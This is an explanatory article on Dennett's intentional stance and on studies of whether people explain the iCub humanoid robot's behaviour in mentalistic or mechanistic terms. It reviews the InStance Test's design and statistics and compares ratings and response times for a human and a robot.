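# Do people adopt the intentional stance toward the iCub robot?

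## Dennett's three stances and the iCub robot

The intentional stance is a way of explaining and predicting what a system does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) distinguished it from two other stances. In the design stance, people explain and predict a system's behaviour from what its makers built it to do. In the physical stance, they use physical laws and the system's physical state. People routinely take the intentional stance toward one another, mostly without noticing. Since 2016, the psychologist Agnieszka Wykowska and her group at the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Genoa have studied whether people also take it toward robots, using iCub, a humanoid robot about as tall as a small child. Their methods include a picture questionnaire, response times, pupil size, recordings of brain activity, and tasks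 in which people follow or meet the robot's gaze.

### One machine seen from three stances

A robot vacuum cleaner stops halfway across a living room, turns, and heads for its charging dock. From the physical stance, the cleaner turns right because its left wheel spins faster than its right, which follows from the battery's voltage, the current in the two wheel motors and the grip of the carpet. From the design stance, we can ignore these details and say that the cleaner is returning to its dock because its charge has dropped below the level at which the manufacturer built it to do so. From the intentional stance, the cleaner wants to recharge and believes that its dock is behind the sofa.

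These explanations can all be correct at once, but they require different amounts of knowledge and fail in different situations. Suppose someone moves the dock to the kitchen while the cleaner is working elsewhere. Using the intentional stance, a person can quickly predict that the cleaner will drive to the sofa, because it believes the dock is there. An engineer can make the same prediction from the design stance, but only by knowing that this model stores a map and how it updates the map. If hair has jammed one of the wheels, predicting that the cleaner will go round in circles requires the physical stance.

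Dennett (1971) introduced the three stances in *Intentional Systems* using the example of a chess-playing computer. An opponent who knew the program could take the design stance and work out its reply to any move by following the instructions. An engineer could in principle take the physical stance and trace the electricity through the machine until it printed its move, though Dennett thought the labour would be pointless. The best chess programs of the day were already too complex for even their designers to predict in either way. An opponent could still take the intentional stance, working out which move would be most rational given the rules and goals of chess and expecting the computer to make it. Dennett regarded the choice between stances as practical. The same person can consistently take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving its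 program and the physical stance when repairing it.

The easier stances require extra assumptions. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that nothing is broken. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, illustrated this with an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell at a glance when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what it will do when pumped full of liquid helium requires physics. Someone who takes the intentional stance also assumes that the design is good. If a chess program often misses knight forks, an opponent who expects the best move every time will sometimes predict its moves wrongly.

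### How the stance produces a prediction

In *True Believers* Dennett set the strategy out as a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

An example from the 1971 paper illustrates the steps. A mouse can see a cat waiting at a mousehole on its left and cheese at another on its right. An observer assumes that the mouse believes the cat is on the left and the cheese is on the right, and that it wants to eat the cheese and avoid the cat. The observer then predicts that the mouse will go right, without needing to know how mouse brains work or what training this mouse has had.

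Dennett gave rules for working out what a system ought to believe and want. By default, an observer should assume that the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. If the observer attributes a false belief, they need to explain how it arose, and the explanation will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man may wrongly believe something because he rightly believes that Jones told him so, that Jones is clever, and that Jones didn't mean to deceive him. The vacuum cleaner's mistake about its dock can be explained in the same way, since the dock was behind the sofa when the cleaner last recorded its position. For desires, the observer starts with a basic list, which for people includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds whatever the system believes to be the best means to those ends.

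These steps depend on assuming that the agent is rational, including that it draws the obvious conclusions from its beliefs and desires. Dennett argued that without this assumption, an observer could never rule out the agent doing something utterly stupid, and so could not predict its behavior. The observer starts by assuming ideal rationality and revises downward as the evidence requires, since Dennett did not suppose that people or machines are perfectly rational. Because the assumption of rationality is part of the definition of the intentional stance, any attempt to measure the stance has to account for it.

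### Whether the beliefs have to be real

In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The definition is silent on whether the system "really" has them. He considered doubts on that score misplaced, because they make no difference to the calculation. A chess player who prefers to speak of the computer's "information store" and "goal specifications" will arrive at the same forecast as one who speaks of what it believes and wants. He also made the notion relative to an observer: whether something counts as an intentional system depends on how the person trying to make sense of its behaviour goes about it. (*True Believers* contains a stronger thesis, that anything the strategy predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer in the fullest sense.)

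By this standard, very simple things qualify. Dennett was content to apply the strategy to clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician had described to him as wanting to find the best way to ground. It would therefore not be surprising that someone can take the intentional stance toward a humanoid robot. Dennett held that the stance is useful when there is reason to think a system is well designed and when predicting its behavior from its design or physics is impractical. This is advice about when to use the strategy, and it leaves open the psychological question of which explanation people actually choose when they could explain a robot's behavior either intentionally or mechanically.

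### Mentalizing, anthropomorphism and consciousness

The intentional stance is easy to confuse with mentalizing, which psychologists had already studied extensively in their work on how people understand minds. Mentalizing means working out which particular mental state lies behind a particular piece of behaviour. Its classic test is the false-belief task, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. Participants are asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, but many young children say the box.

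A child who fails the Sally-Anne test still takes the intentional stance, because the child explains Sally's behavior by a belief and a desire. The child expects Sally to look in the box because she wants her marble and, the child supposes, knows it is there. In Dennett's procedure, the mistake comes at the second step, where the child credits Sally with knowing something she had no chance to learn. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, used this case to argue that the stance is necessary but not sufficient for understanding another person's mental states. They concluded that while a test of mentalizing compares one mental state with another, such as a true belief with a false one, a test of the intentional stance has to compare an explanation by mental states with an explanation by design or physics.

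Before the iCub studies, Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues (2012) drew a similar distinction in *I See What You Mean*. They described taking the intentional stance as deciding whether an agent can have intentions at all, and mentalizing as reasoning about which intentions it has. In their example, I will probably look if a person points at something to show it to me, but not if the lever of a broken machine happens to point the same way, because I do not take the lever to be telling me anything.

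This differs slightly from Dennett's notion. His procedure includes working out particular beliefs, which Wiese and colleagues assign to mentalizing. They also tied the stance to the mental category "human", whose members are taken to have minds. Dennett's chess player knows throughout that the computer is a machine and never puts it in that category, but he treats it as rational because he would otherwise lose. Deciding what kind of thing something is and choosing how to predict its behavior often go together, but an experiment that changes one may not change the other.

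Anthropomorphism is the ascription of any human trait to something that is not human, which makes it broader than the intentional stance, as Marchesi and colleagues point out. Someone who names a robot vacuum cleaner and finds it cute is anthropomorphizing it, but may still explain every turn it makes by its programming. The intentional stance requires very little human likeness. Dennett imagined travellers on a distant planet who predict its inhabitants' behaviour from their needs and surroundings, even though the creatures are otherwise unlike people and may sense the world by radar. He called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" because the travellers carry over only the ideas of rationality, perception and action.

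A person can take the intentional stance toward a thing without believing that it is conscious. Dennett wrote that we treat chess computers as intentional systems regardless of what they are made of or whether they are conscious. The Genoa group took the same position on robots. In *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, Schellen and Wykowska (2019) state that social robots have no beliefs or desires in the everyday sense, although engineers may program them to act as if they did. Whether the people who interact with robots believe they have such states is a separate question. Marchesi and colleagues describe someone who gets a useless answer from a phone's voice assistant and asks it, in exasperation, why it is so stupid. Few people who do this would maintain, on reflection, that the phone has a mind. Mentalistic words alone do not show that a speaker has made an ontological commitment, which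 is the belief that the ascribed mental states really exist.

### The robot

iCub grew out of RobotCub, a project that the European Union funded to give researchers on embodied cognition (roughly, the study of how having a body shapes thought) a common machine to work with. Parmiggiani, Maggiali and colleagues (2012), in *The Design of the iCub Humanoid Robot*, describe how the engineers began from the size of a three-year-old child and published the mechanical drawings, electronics and software for anyone to use. The name, IIT explains, combines the "I" of "I, robot" with the man-cub of Kipling's *Jungle Book*.

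The finished robot is closer to a four-year-old in size. *Technical specifications of the iCub platform* (Maggiali, Fiorio and colleagues, 2019) gives its height as about 105 centimetres and its weight as 33 kilograms with the battery pack. It has 53 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving: three in the eyes, three in the neck, three in the torso, seven in each arm, nine in each hand and six in each leg. The eyes matter most for the experiments. Each eyeball contains a camera, and the pair can follow a moving object or converge on a near one, so iCub can visibly look at a person, at an object, or away. Small lights behind the face panel form the mouth and eyebrows and give the robot a limited range of expressions.

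The robot itself determines little of what participants see it do in these experiments. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* (Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2024) describes a gaze experiment in which iCub looked toward one of five positions: a resting point, the participant's eyes, an empty spot on the desk, a screen on the left or a screen on the right. The experimenters also fixed the timing, at 200 milliseconds for eye movements and 400 for neck movements. Some of the behaviour did respond to the participant, because software used the robot's cameras to find the participant's eyes. When the software failed to find them, iCub looked at a preset point at about the right height. For livelier interactions, the group has used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person operates the robot.

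In *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*, another IIT team (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021) staged a convincing meeting between iCub and each participant. As the participant arrived, iCub turned, waved, said hello and announced that they would play a game together. iCub's actions were scripted, and an experimenter at the side of the room timed them to look natural. Participants then played in another room with a partner they took to be iCub, but a computer algorithm generated all of that partner's answers.

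Experimenters work this way for control. A programmed robot can repeat a glance almost exactly, which a human actor cannot do, and a laboratory in Singapore could repeat the Genoa procedures with its own iCub. The drawback is that the robot's behaviour has a mundane explanation. When iCub looks to the left, it is usually because a program has moved its neck to a stored set of angles. In a Wizard of Oz scene, the beliefs and intentions behind the greeting are the operator's.

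### The InStance project

Most of the group's work on this question comes from InStance, short for "Intentional Stance for Social Attunement". The European Research Council funded it with a starting grant, which supports scientists who are building their own teams. IIT's *Intentional stance for social attunement* lists a budget of 1,499,937 euros for 2017 to 2022. The project ran more than 80 experiments with over 2,800 participants and produced 95 publications, according to CORDIS's *Intentional stance for social attunement*, the final report in the European Commission's database of research results.

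The project investigated when people adopt the intentional stance toward a robot, and whether adopting it changes how they attend to the robot and engage with it. The second question concerns what the group calls "social attunement", the mechanisms people use when interacting with one another. These include joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing, and the ability to see that my right is your left when we sit face to face. The pointing example shows how the two questions are connected. If people follow a pointing arm only when they think somebody means to show them something, they won't follow the arm of a robot they regard as mere machinery. The original proposal, as CORDIS records it, started from this concern: people consider artificial agents mindless, so they tend not to attune to them, and robots may therefore work poorly wherever interaction is essential.

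The researchers focused on four factors that might influence whether people adopt the intentional stance: subtle human-like features of the robot's movement, its social signals (such as eye contact), the person's cultural background, and the person's familiarity with robots.

The two questions call for different experiments. To study what the stance does, researchers have to induce it in some people and not in others, which they have usually done by telling participants that a human or a program controls the robot. Studying what causes the stance requires a way to detect it, and in 2019 Schellen and Wykowska called the lack of a reliable one a major obstacle for the field. If asked directly which stance they had taken, people would need to know Dennett's vocabulary and observe their own thinking accurately, which people do badly. The group's solution was the InStance Test, a questionnaire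 that asks people to explain photographs of iCub.

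## The InStance Test: explaining photographs of iCub

People who take the InStance Test look at a short photo story about iCub and indicate which of two sentences explains it better, one referring to a mental state and the other to the robot's design or machinery. Marchesi and colleagues created 34 of these stories for their 2019 study and tested them online with 106 Italian speakers aged 18 to 72. They wanted to find out whether people would at least sometimes choose the mentalistic explanation, and to establish a baseline score for iCub so that later experiments could check whether changing the robot's behaviour or the situation shifted people's scores.

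### The stories and their sentences

Each story consists of three photographs in a row. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) describes one in which iCub is playing cards with a person. In the middle photograph, the person looks away, distracted, and iCub leans toward the person's cards. In the last, iCub is back where it started. The participant moves a slider below the photographs, which has a sentence at each end, toward the sentence that seems to describe the story more plausibly. Datteri also quotes the sentences for two other stories, and a Live Science news report, *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind*, quotes a fourth pair.

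| Story | Mechanistic sentence | Mentalistic sentence |
|---|---|---|
| iCub leans over during a card game | "iCub was unbalanced for a moment" | "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at his opponent's cards" |
| iCub gazes at a ball in different places on a table that also holds a cube and a pyramid | "iCub categorises objects by their shape" | "iCub likes round objects" |
| A person points at a ball and iCub hands it to her | "iCub tracked the girl's hand movements" | "iCub understood that the girl wants the ball" |
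| iCub picks one of several tools from a table | "grasped the closest object" | "was fascinated by tool use" |

iCub is alone in 20 of the stories and appears with one or two people in 13, and in one a human arm points at an object. The robot's actions are simple ones: grasping, pointing, looking and turning its head. The researchers kept its facial expression the same throughout, because a smile in one story might have led people to favor the mentalistic sentence.

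One sentence in a pair can explain the photographs better than the other. In the card game, iCub leans over just as the other player looks away. Cheating would explain that timing, but if iCub had lost its balance, the timing would be a coincidence. A participant might therefore prefer the cheating sentence because it fits the photographs better, whatever they usually think about robots. For other stories, the mechanistic sentence may fit better. Marchesi and colleagues tried to make the two sentences in each pair equally plausible, but acknowledged that this needed a deeper analysis than they had given it.

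The researchers checked whether the sentences were recognisably mentalistic or mechanistic. Before the study, 14 volunteers with philosophy degrees rated each sentence from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The raters saw no photographs and did not know that the sentences were about a robot, because the researchers had replaced iCub's name with "Agent A". The mentalistic sentences averaged 8.2, well above the midpoint of 5, but the mechanistic sentences averaged 4.3, only slightly below it.

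Hiding the robot may have caused part of the problem. Anyone can be unbalanced for a moment, so a sentence like that sounds mechanical mainly to a reader who knows it describes a machine. The researchers treated a sentence as unclear if its average rating fell between 4 and 5. Of the 15 unclear sentences, 14 were meant to be mechanistic, and the researchers revised 15 of their 35 original pairs. They reported no second round of ratings, so the figures of 8.2 and 4.3 describe the drafts, and it is unknown how clearly the final mechanistic sentences come across as mechanistic.

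Datteri doubts that all of the test's mechanistic descriptions avoid attributing mental states to iCub. He argues that to track a hand, iCub needs an internal representation that changes as the hand moves, and that attributing such a representation to a robot is close to attributing a mental state to it. A participant who chooses "tracked" over "understood" may therefore still be choosing a mentalistic description, but one that attributes less to the robot.

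### From slider positions to a score

The slider starts in the middle. To score an answer, the researchers convert the slider's final position to a number from 0, at the mechanistic sentence, to 100, at the mentalistic one. Someone who thinks iCub was probably cheating and leaves the slider three-quarters of the way from the balance sentence to the cheating sentence gets 75 for that story. The participant's InStance score is the average of the 34 numbers. The mentalistic sentence is on the right in half the stories and on the left in the other half, so a habit of dragging the slider to the right does not raise the score. Each participant sees the stories in a random order.

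Very different responses can produce the same average score. A person who never moves the slider, and so expresses no preference, scores 50. The score is also 50 for someone who expresses 34 strong preferences by dragging the slider all the way to the mentalistic sentence in 17 stories and all the way to the mechanistic sentence in the other 17.

The 106 participants had a mean InStance score of 40.73. Someone who always chose the mechanistic extreme would score 0. Marchesi and colleagues found that the mean differed significantly from 0 (t = 28.80) and took this as evidence that participants sometimes chose mentalistic explanations.

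Comparing the average rating with 0 proves little, because nobody can score below 0, so any hesitation, slip or half-hearted answer raises the average. The average could equal 0 only if all 106 people had set the slider to 0 in all 34 stories. Even the most mechanistic story had an average rating of 10.07, which is about five standard errors above 0, although a rating that low would ordinarily mean that people rejected the mentalistic sentence. (A standard error is the typical amount by which a sample's average misses the true one.) People who moved the slider at random would average about 50 and pass this comparison even more easily.

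The midpoint of 50 is a more useful reference, because a rating there favours neither sentence. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.4 points for the overall mean, so the mean is more than six standard errors below 50, and there is little doubt that participants leaned toward the mechanistic explanations on average. Marchesi and colleagues described the result as a slight mechanistic bias. However, 50 marks a balance between two particular sentences, and different sentences for the same photographs would probably have produced a different mean.

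The individual stories are better evidence that people sometimes explain iCub mentalistically. Their averages ranged from 10.07 to 78.16. Nine of the 34 were above 50, and for at least a few, the typical answer was clearly on the mentalistic side.

### Whether the items measure one thing

A score averaged over 34 stories is useful only if the answers have something in common. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, which compares how much people differ on the single items with how much they differ on the total:

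α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

Here k is the number of items, and variance measures how widely people's answers spread. If answers to different items were unrelated, high answers on some would cancel low answers on others. The variance of the totals would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be 0. If people who gave mentalistic answers to one story tended to give them to the rest, the totals would spread much further, and alpha would approach 1. In the 2019 data, the item variances add up to about 47,700 and the variance of the totals is about 245,000, so alpha is 34/33 × (1 − 0.195), or 0.83. Researchers generally regard anything above 0.7 or 0.8 as good. Leaving out any single story changed alpha by no more than about 0.01.

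Alpha also rises with the number of items, however. With 34 items, a value of 0.83 requires an average correlation of only about 0.13 between stories. How someone explained the card game therefore predicts very little about how they will explain the tools, even though the total over all the stories is fairly dependable. A high alpha also doesn't show what the stories measure in common. It could be a readiness to take the intentional stance, but a preference for the livelier of two sentences would produce the same statistic.

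The researchers found no relationship between the InStance score and participants' age, gender, education, or numbers of children and siblings. They also found none with performance on two tests of mentalizing, in which participants chose the adjective that best described a pair of photographed eyes and picked the right ending for a wordless cartoon. But nearly everyone did so well on both tests that scores hardly varied, so the result leaves open whether mentalizing ability is related to the InStance score. A weak relationship would make sense, since a person can take the intentional stance and still ascribe the wrong belief.

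Familiarity with robots had no significant effect either. The 17 people with some experience of robots averaged 36.69, and the 89 with none averaged 41.50. With a group of only 17, the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

### Two kinds of answer, but not two kinds of people

Marchesi and colleagues then focused on the 89 people who were unfamiliar with robots, as the closest match to the general public. They called the 62 people (69.7%) with InStance scores below 50 the Mechanistic group and the 27 (30.3%) with scores above 50 the Mentalistic group. The groups' average scores, 34.19 and 58.27, both differed significantly from 50. This was almost inevitable, because the researchers had sorted people by which side of 50 they scored on.

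The InStance scores of the 89 participants formed a single hump, close to a normal distribution, so the data do not support the two types of person that the labels suggest. The cutoff at 50 falls on one side of that hump. People who scored 49 and 51 are put in different groups, though they may have answered almost identically. Even the Mentalistic group averaged only about eight points past the midpoint.

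The raw ratings looked quite different from the averages. When the researchers plotted every answer to every story, the answers formed a U, with many near 0, many near 100, and comparatively few in between. The standard deviations they reported for each story, across all 106 participants, are consistent with this. If people had placed the slider evenly along its length, the standard deviation for a story would have been about 29 points. It was larger in 32 of the 34 stories, reaching 42. The maximum possible is about 50, when half the people choose one extreme and half the other.

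The U and the hump are compatible if most people use both ends of the slider, choosing a firmly mentalistic explanation for one story and a firmly mechanistic one for the next. A score of 41 would then describe someone who mostly explains the robot as a machine but fairly often explains it in mental terms, rather than someone who finds iCub 41% minded. This agrees with Dennett's view that people switch to whichever stance works best at the moment.

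Marchesi and colleagues offered a similar interpretation. They also drew on the philosopher Donald Davidson's idea that people have a rich vocabulary for mindless things and another for thinking agents, but little for whatever lies between. Alternatively, some people may drag a slider to the end whatever the subject, because two sentences with a slider between them look like a question with two answers. Giving the same people a slider between two mechanistic explanations of the same photographs would help to separate these accounts.

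### Does it matter whether iCub has company?

The 2019 paper reports no difference between stories in which iCub is with people and those in which it is alone. The researchers based this conclusion on a principal-components analysis, which finds groups of items whose scores rise and fall together across participants. They reasoned that if the number of people in a story mattered, stories with the same number would cluster on the same component. The stories did not cluster this way, and the three components they extracted accounted for only 30% of the variation in the answers.

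That analysis cannot show whether showing a person with the robot raises the ratings. If every participant added 15 points whenever a person appeared in the photographs, the averages for the two kinds of story would differ by 15 points. The correlations between stories would not change, because adding the same amount to everyone's rating does not affect a correlation.

The averages did differ by about that much. The 13 stories with people in them average 50.4, and the other 21, including the one with the pointing arm, average 34.8. Eight of the nine stories that scored above 50 have a person in them. Including people does not guarantee a high rating, since the only two stories with two people averaged 33.27 and 24.42.

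Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) revised the test in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*. They gave a French translation of all 34 stories to 353 people, about ten per story, compared with about three per story in the first study. They discarded two stories that 23 participants had found confusing, then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of stories that people tend to answer in similar ways. They removed stories step by step, keeping those that clearly belonged to one group and made it more consistent. This left two groups of six stories, one in which iCub interacts with a person and one in which it acts alone.

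The average score was 50.78 for the social stories and 30.62 for the solitary ones. Scores on the two kinds of story correlated at 0.55, so people who gave mentalistic answers to one tended to give them to the other. The researchers also grouped participants by their pattern of answers. The cluster with intermediate scores showed the largest difference between the two kinds of story, averaging 53.11 for the social stories and 23.63 for the solitary ones.

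Several differences may explain why the groups emerged in 2021 and not in 2019. The second sample was more than three times as large. The 2019 analysis also used a technique that forces the components to be independent, which is a poor fit for two factors that correlate at 0.55. Finally, Spatola and colleagues kept the stories that formed clean groups and dropped nearly two-thirds of the test, so their result shows only that 12 of the 34 stories divide neatly into two sets. The alphas of the two short scales, 0.77 and 0.74, are probably slightly inflated as well, because the researchers chose the items partly to raise them.

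Spatola and colleagues ran a second study with 135 new French speakers, who saw only the 12 stories, because choosing items and testing them on the same people can produce a structure that exists only in that sample. This time they used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify the groups of items beforehand and measure how well the data fit. A two-factor model fitted acceptably on most standard indices, but its normed fit index was 0.80, below the recommended 0.90. A one-factor model fitted almost as well. For example, its comparative fit index was 0.90, the recommended minimum, compared with 0.92 for the two-factor model.

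The case for two distinct scales is thus rather thin, and the researchers left open whether they had found separate dimensions or two sides of one thing. The difference in averages, on the other hand, has turned up in every sample:

| Sample | Stories | iCub with people | iCub without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 Italian speakers, 2019 | 34 | 50.4 | 34.8 |
| 353 French speakers, 2021 | 12 | 50.78 | 30.62 |
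| 135 French speakers, 2021 | 12 | 49.19 | 28.35 |

Why a partner makes a difference is less certain. Spatola and colleagues suggest that an interaction is harder to follow than a solitary action, so people adopt the intentional stance to simplify it, and that watching an interaction engages the mental processes people use to understand one another. But the sentences differ along with the photographs. When iCub has a partner, the mentalistic sentence can describe cheating at cards or understanding what a girl wants, familiar motives that fit the scene well. When iCub is alone with some objects, the mentalistic sentence describes something like a fondness for round things. Neither study showed the same movement with the same two sentences both with and without a person present.

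### What goes with a high score

The French participants also completed several other questionnaires, which the researchers used to check whether the test measures the intentional stance. One of them measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In their introduction, Spatola and colleagues predicted that people with a higher need for cognition would score lower, meaning they would be less inclined to take the intentional stance. They argued that human motives come to mind first, and that replacing them with a more accurate mechanical account takes effort, which these people are more willing to make.

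The correlations were positive, at 0.22 for the social stories and 0.26 for the solitary ones. People who disliked effortful thinking scored slightly lower (−0.19 for both). The researchers nevertheless wrote in their results section that the data supported their hypothesis, which they now stated in the opposite direction. They explained that people with a high need for cognition want to feel in control of their surroundings, and that ascribing goals to a robot makes it more predictable.

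That may be true, but the data cannot count as support for it, because the same paper contains an argument for the opposite result. The relationship is also small, accounting for roughly 5 to 7% of the variation in scores, and the second study did not include the measure. There was better support for the prediction about need for closure. People who dislike ambiguity and want firm answers scored somewhat higher, as predicted in the introduction, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.25.

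Participants also rated a picture of iCub on an anthropomorphism scale. Those with higher InStance scores found the robot more agentic (for example, "self-reliant"), more sociable ("warm") and more alive, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.44, but no more or less creepy. This fits the view that the intentional stance and anthropomorphism are related but distinct. The researchers emphasised agency, the part of the scale closest to having intentions. But for the solitary stories, the correlation with sociability (0.44) was slightly higher than the one with agency (0.41). The scores are therefore not specific to intentions and may partly reflect a general warmth toward the robot. Spatola and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether the InStance Test can be distinguished from related measures.

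In the second study, participants rated a picture of another humanoid, either NAO or Pepper, and the correlations were weaker. Scores on the social stories still correlated with seeing the other robot as agentic, sociable and alive (0.21 to 0.32), but scores on the solitary stories correlated only with seeing it as sociable. The test therefore seems to measure partly an attitude to humanoid robots in general and partly an attitude to iCub in particular.

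People who worried about the social consequences of robots scored lower, as the researchers expected (correlations of −0.32 and −0.24). The published correlations for nervousness about dealing with robots in person are positive (0.33 and 0.36), although the researchers describe them as being in the expected direction. Unless they reversed the scoring of that subscale, either the numbers or the description must be wrong.

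### Limits of the format

The two sentences share one slider, so agreeing more with one means agreeing less with the other. But both explanations can be true, as they were for the robot vacuum cleaner. Someone who finds both apt can only put the slider in the middle, the same place as people who find neither apt or have no opinion. Spatola and colleagues describe the opposition between mentalistic and mechanistic reasoning as an unproven assumption of the test. Asking people to rate each sentence separately would be a simple way to check it.

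Two options may also be too few. *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots* (Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental platform in which a language model explains the same behaviour of a simulated robot in mentalistic, mechanistic or teleological terms. A teleological explanation, such as "iCub leaned over to see the cards", says what a behaviour is for without mentioning any mental state. The InStance Test has no separate option for this kind of explanation.

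The score also does not distinguish participants who believe that iCub wanted to cheat from those who simply find this a convenient way to describe the scene, as Datteri points out. He further objects that the test leaves out the assumption of rationality.

The test is also limited because photographs don't show movement. A viewer of the card game sees iCub upright, then leaning, then upright again, and has to imagine how it moved in between. A sudden lurch would suggest that iCub lost its balance, while a slow, smooth lean would suggest that it was cheating. The researchers also digitally edited images in ten of the 34 stories and called all the scenarios fictional. The ratings show how people interpret a staged story about iCub, and they might interpret the robot differently if it leaned toward their own cards.

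These weaknesses matter less when researchers use the test to measure change. If similar people give more mentalistic answers after one experience with iCub than after another, the oddities of the sentences cannot easily explain the difference, provided the stories are equally difficult. *I Am Looking for Your Mind* (Marchesi, Bossi and colleagues, 2021) divided the 34 stories into two sets of 17 with almost the same average in the original data (40.60 and 40.85), so that each participant could complete one set after each of two encounters with the robot without repeating a story.

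The baseline mean of 40.73 for iCub would be more informative beside the mean for a robot arm or a person, but Marchesi and colleagues saw difficulties with both comparisons. Many of the mentalistic sentences concern where iCub is looking or what it is "surprised to see", which would make no sense for a machine without eyes. They tried a version with a human in iCub's place, but participants found it strange to explain a person's behaviour by things like the calibration of motors.

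## iCub compared with a human: ratings, response times and pupils

The most direct way to find out whether an InStance score of 41 is high or low would be to show people the same stories with a human in iCub's place. When Marchesi and colleagues tried this in 2019, participants objected to the mechanistic sentences and commented that the person in the photographs seemed robotic and unnatural. The researchers had restricted the person's posture and expressions to match iCub's, and they suspected that this, combined with sentences describing the person as a machine, had made the person seem less human.

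If the mechanistic sentences had been rewritten to suit a person, a difference in scores between the two versions could have come from the wording and not the agent. But with the original sentences, if people reject "calibration" as an explanation of what a person did, their scores rise because that explanation is absurd. This shows little about how readily they think of the person's beliefs and desires.

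### Ratings of a person and a robot in the same kitchen

Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, compared a human with a humanoid robot without using mechanistic explanations. They showed 90 Swedish-speaking university students eight pictures of "Ellis" in a kitchen, each with a one-line description of a behaviour, such as mopping the floor, making a fantastic cake, burning the cake, breaking a glass, or lying about having cooked the dinner. Ellis was a woman in the pictures shown to 47 of the students and a humanoid robot in those shown to the other 43. The students rated how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was on a seven-point scale. They also rated how plausible seven kinds of cause were, including a conscious goal, a temporary state and a disposition.

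The average intentionality ratings for the person and the robot were almost identical, but this is partly because two differences cancelled out:

| Average rating | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional, all eight behaviours | 4.14 | 4.16 |
| Intentional, four desirable behaviours | 5.40 | 5.00 |
| Intentional, four undesirable behaviours | about 2.9 | about 3.3 |
| Controllable, all eight behaviours | 4.61 | 4.08 |

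The students rated the person's good deeds as more intentional than the robot's, but they rated burning the cake and breaking the glass as more intentional when the robot did it. (One passage in the paper reverses the direction for the undesirable behaviours, but the robot's ratings are higher in both the averages and the paper's discussion.) Thellman and colleagues wondered whether people see robots as more malevolent. Another possible explanation is that some students took "intentional" to mean "according to plan". A person who breaks a glass has usually had an accident, whereas a robot that breaks one may have been following its program, so these students would rate the robot higher while thinking of its design. The researchers acknowledged that they could not rule out students understanding such words differently when they applied to a robot.

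The ratings of causes were also similar. They differed significantly in 12 of the 56 possible comparisons (the paper gives the total as 58), and nine of those 12 concerned goals or dispositions. The students found dispositions less plausible as causes of the robot's behaviour than of the human's, but the Swedish word for "disposition" can also mean "personality trait", and people may hesitate to give a robot a personality.

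Thellman and colleagues also measured how closely the students agreed with one another, using the intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when raters give the same ratings and 0 when one person's ratings don't help predict another's. For intentionality it was 0.99 for the person and 0.97 for the robot, and for control 0.97 and 0.88. These figures are for the average of more than 40 raters, which hides most of the disagreement between individuals. The expected agreement between two individual students is r = R / (k − (k − 1)R), where R is the published figure and k is the number of raters. This gives roughly 0.7 for the person and 0.4 for the robot on intentionality, and 0.4 and 0.15 on control. The students therefore disagreed a good deal more about the robot than about the person.

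The researchers inferred from the lower agreement that the students were less confident in taking the intentional stance toward the robot. That may be right, but people can disagree with one another while each is quite sure, and the researchers did not ask anyone how confident they were. Marchesi and colleagues later described the study as if the researchers had asked.

A more serious limitation is that none of the seven kinds of cause referred to programming or machinery. A student who thought that the robot mopped the floor because someone had programmed it to could not say so. Some of the descriptions also presupposed mental states, since anyone who "lies" or "is frustrated" has them. The study shows that people who have to use psychological vocabulary for a robot use it in much the same pattern as for a person. It does not show whether they would choose that vocabulary, and they seem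 to choose it less for machines when tasks give them more freedom in how to answer. Wykowska (2020), in *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition*, cites an experiment with open-ended scenarios in which people ascribed intentions significantly more often to human agents.

Thellman and colleagues gave another reason for caution: the students may have rated the robot without believing that it has a mind. Similarly, someone watching a cartoon understands that Donald Duck is angry because Chip and Dale are trying to steal his pancakes, without believing that Donald exists. People probably differ in whether they believe robots have minds. In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) later found that substantial proportions of participants were realists about robot minds and that others were agnostic.

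### Judging one description at a time

Marchesi, Spatola and colleagues (2021), in *Human vs Humanoid*, used mechanistic explanations again but changed the task. Participants saw a human or a humanoid robot doing something and judged whether a description, either mentalistic or mechanistic, fitted what they saw. Unlike the InStance Test's slider, this let participants accept both descriptions or reject both. They could reject a mechanistic description of a person if it seemed absurd.

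The researchers also timed the answers. Schellen and Wykowska had called for such measures because questionnaires, including the InStance Test and the ratings of Ellis, capture people's considered judgements about a depicted behaviour and may miss their immediate reaction to it. People can easily choose an answer that looks sensible, but they have less control over how quickly they give it.

For the human, participants favoured the mentalistic descriptions and responded to them faster. For the robot, they favoured the mechanistic descriptions, but their response times did not differ between the two kinds. *Human vs Humanoid* concludes that at the "implicit level" revealed by response times, the two stances fit a humanoid robot's behaviour about equally well.

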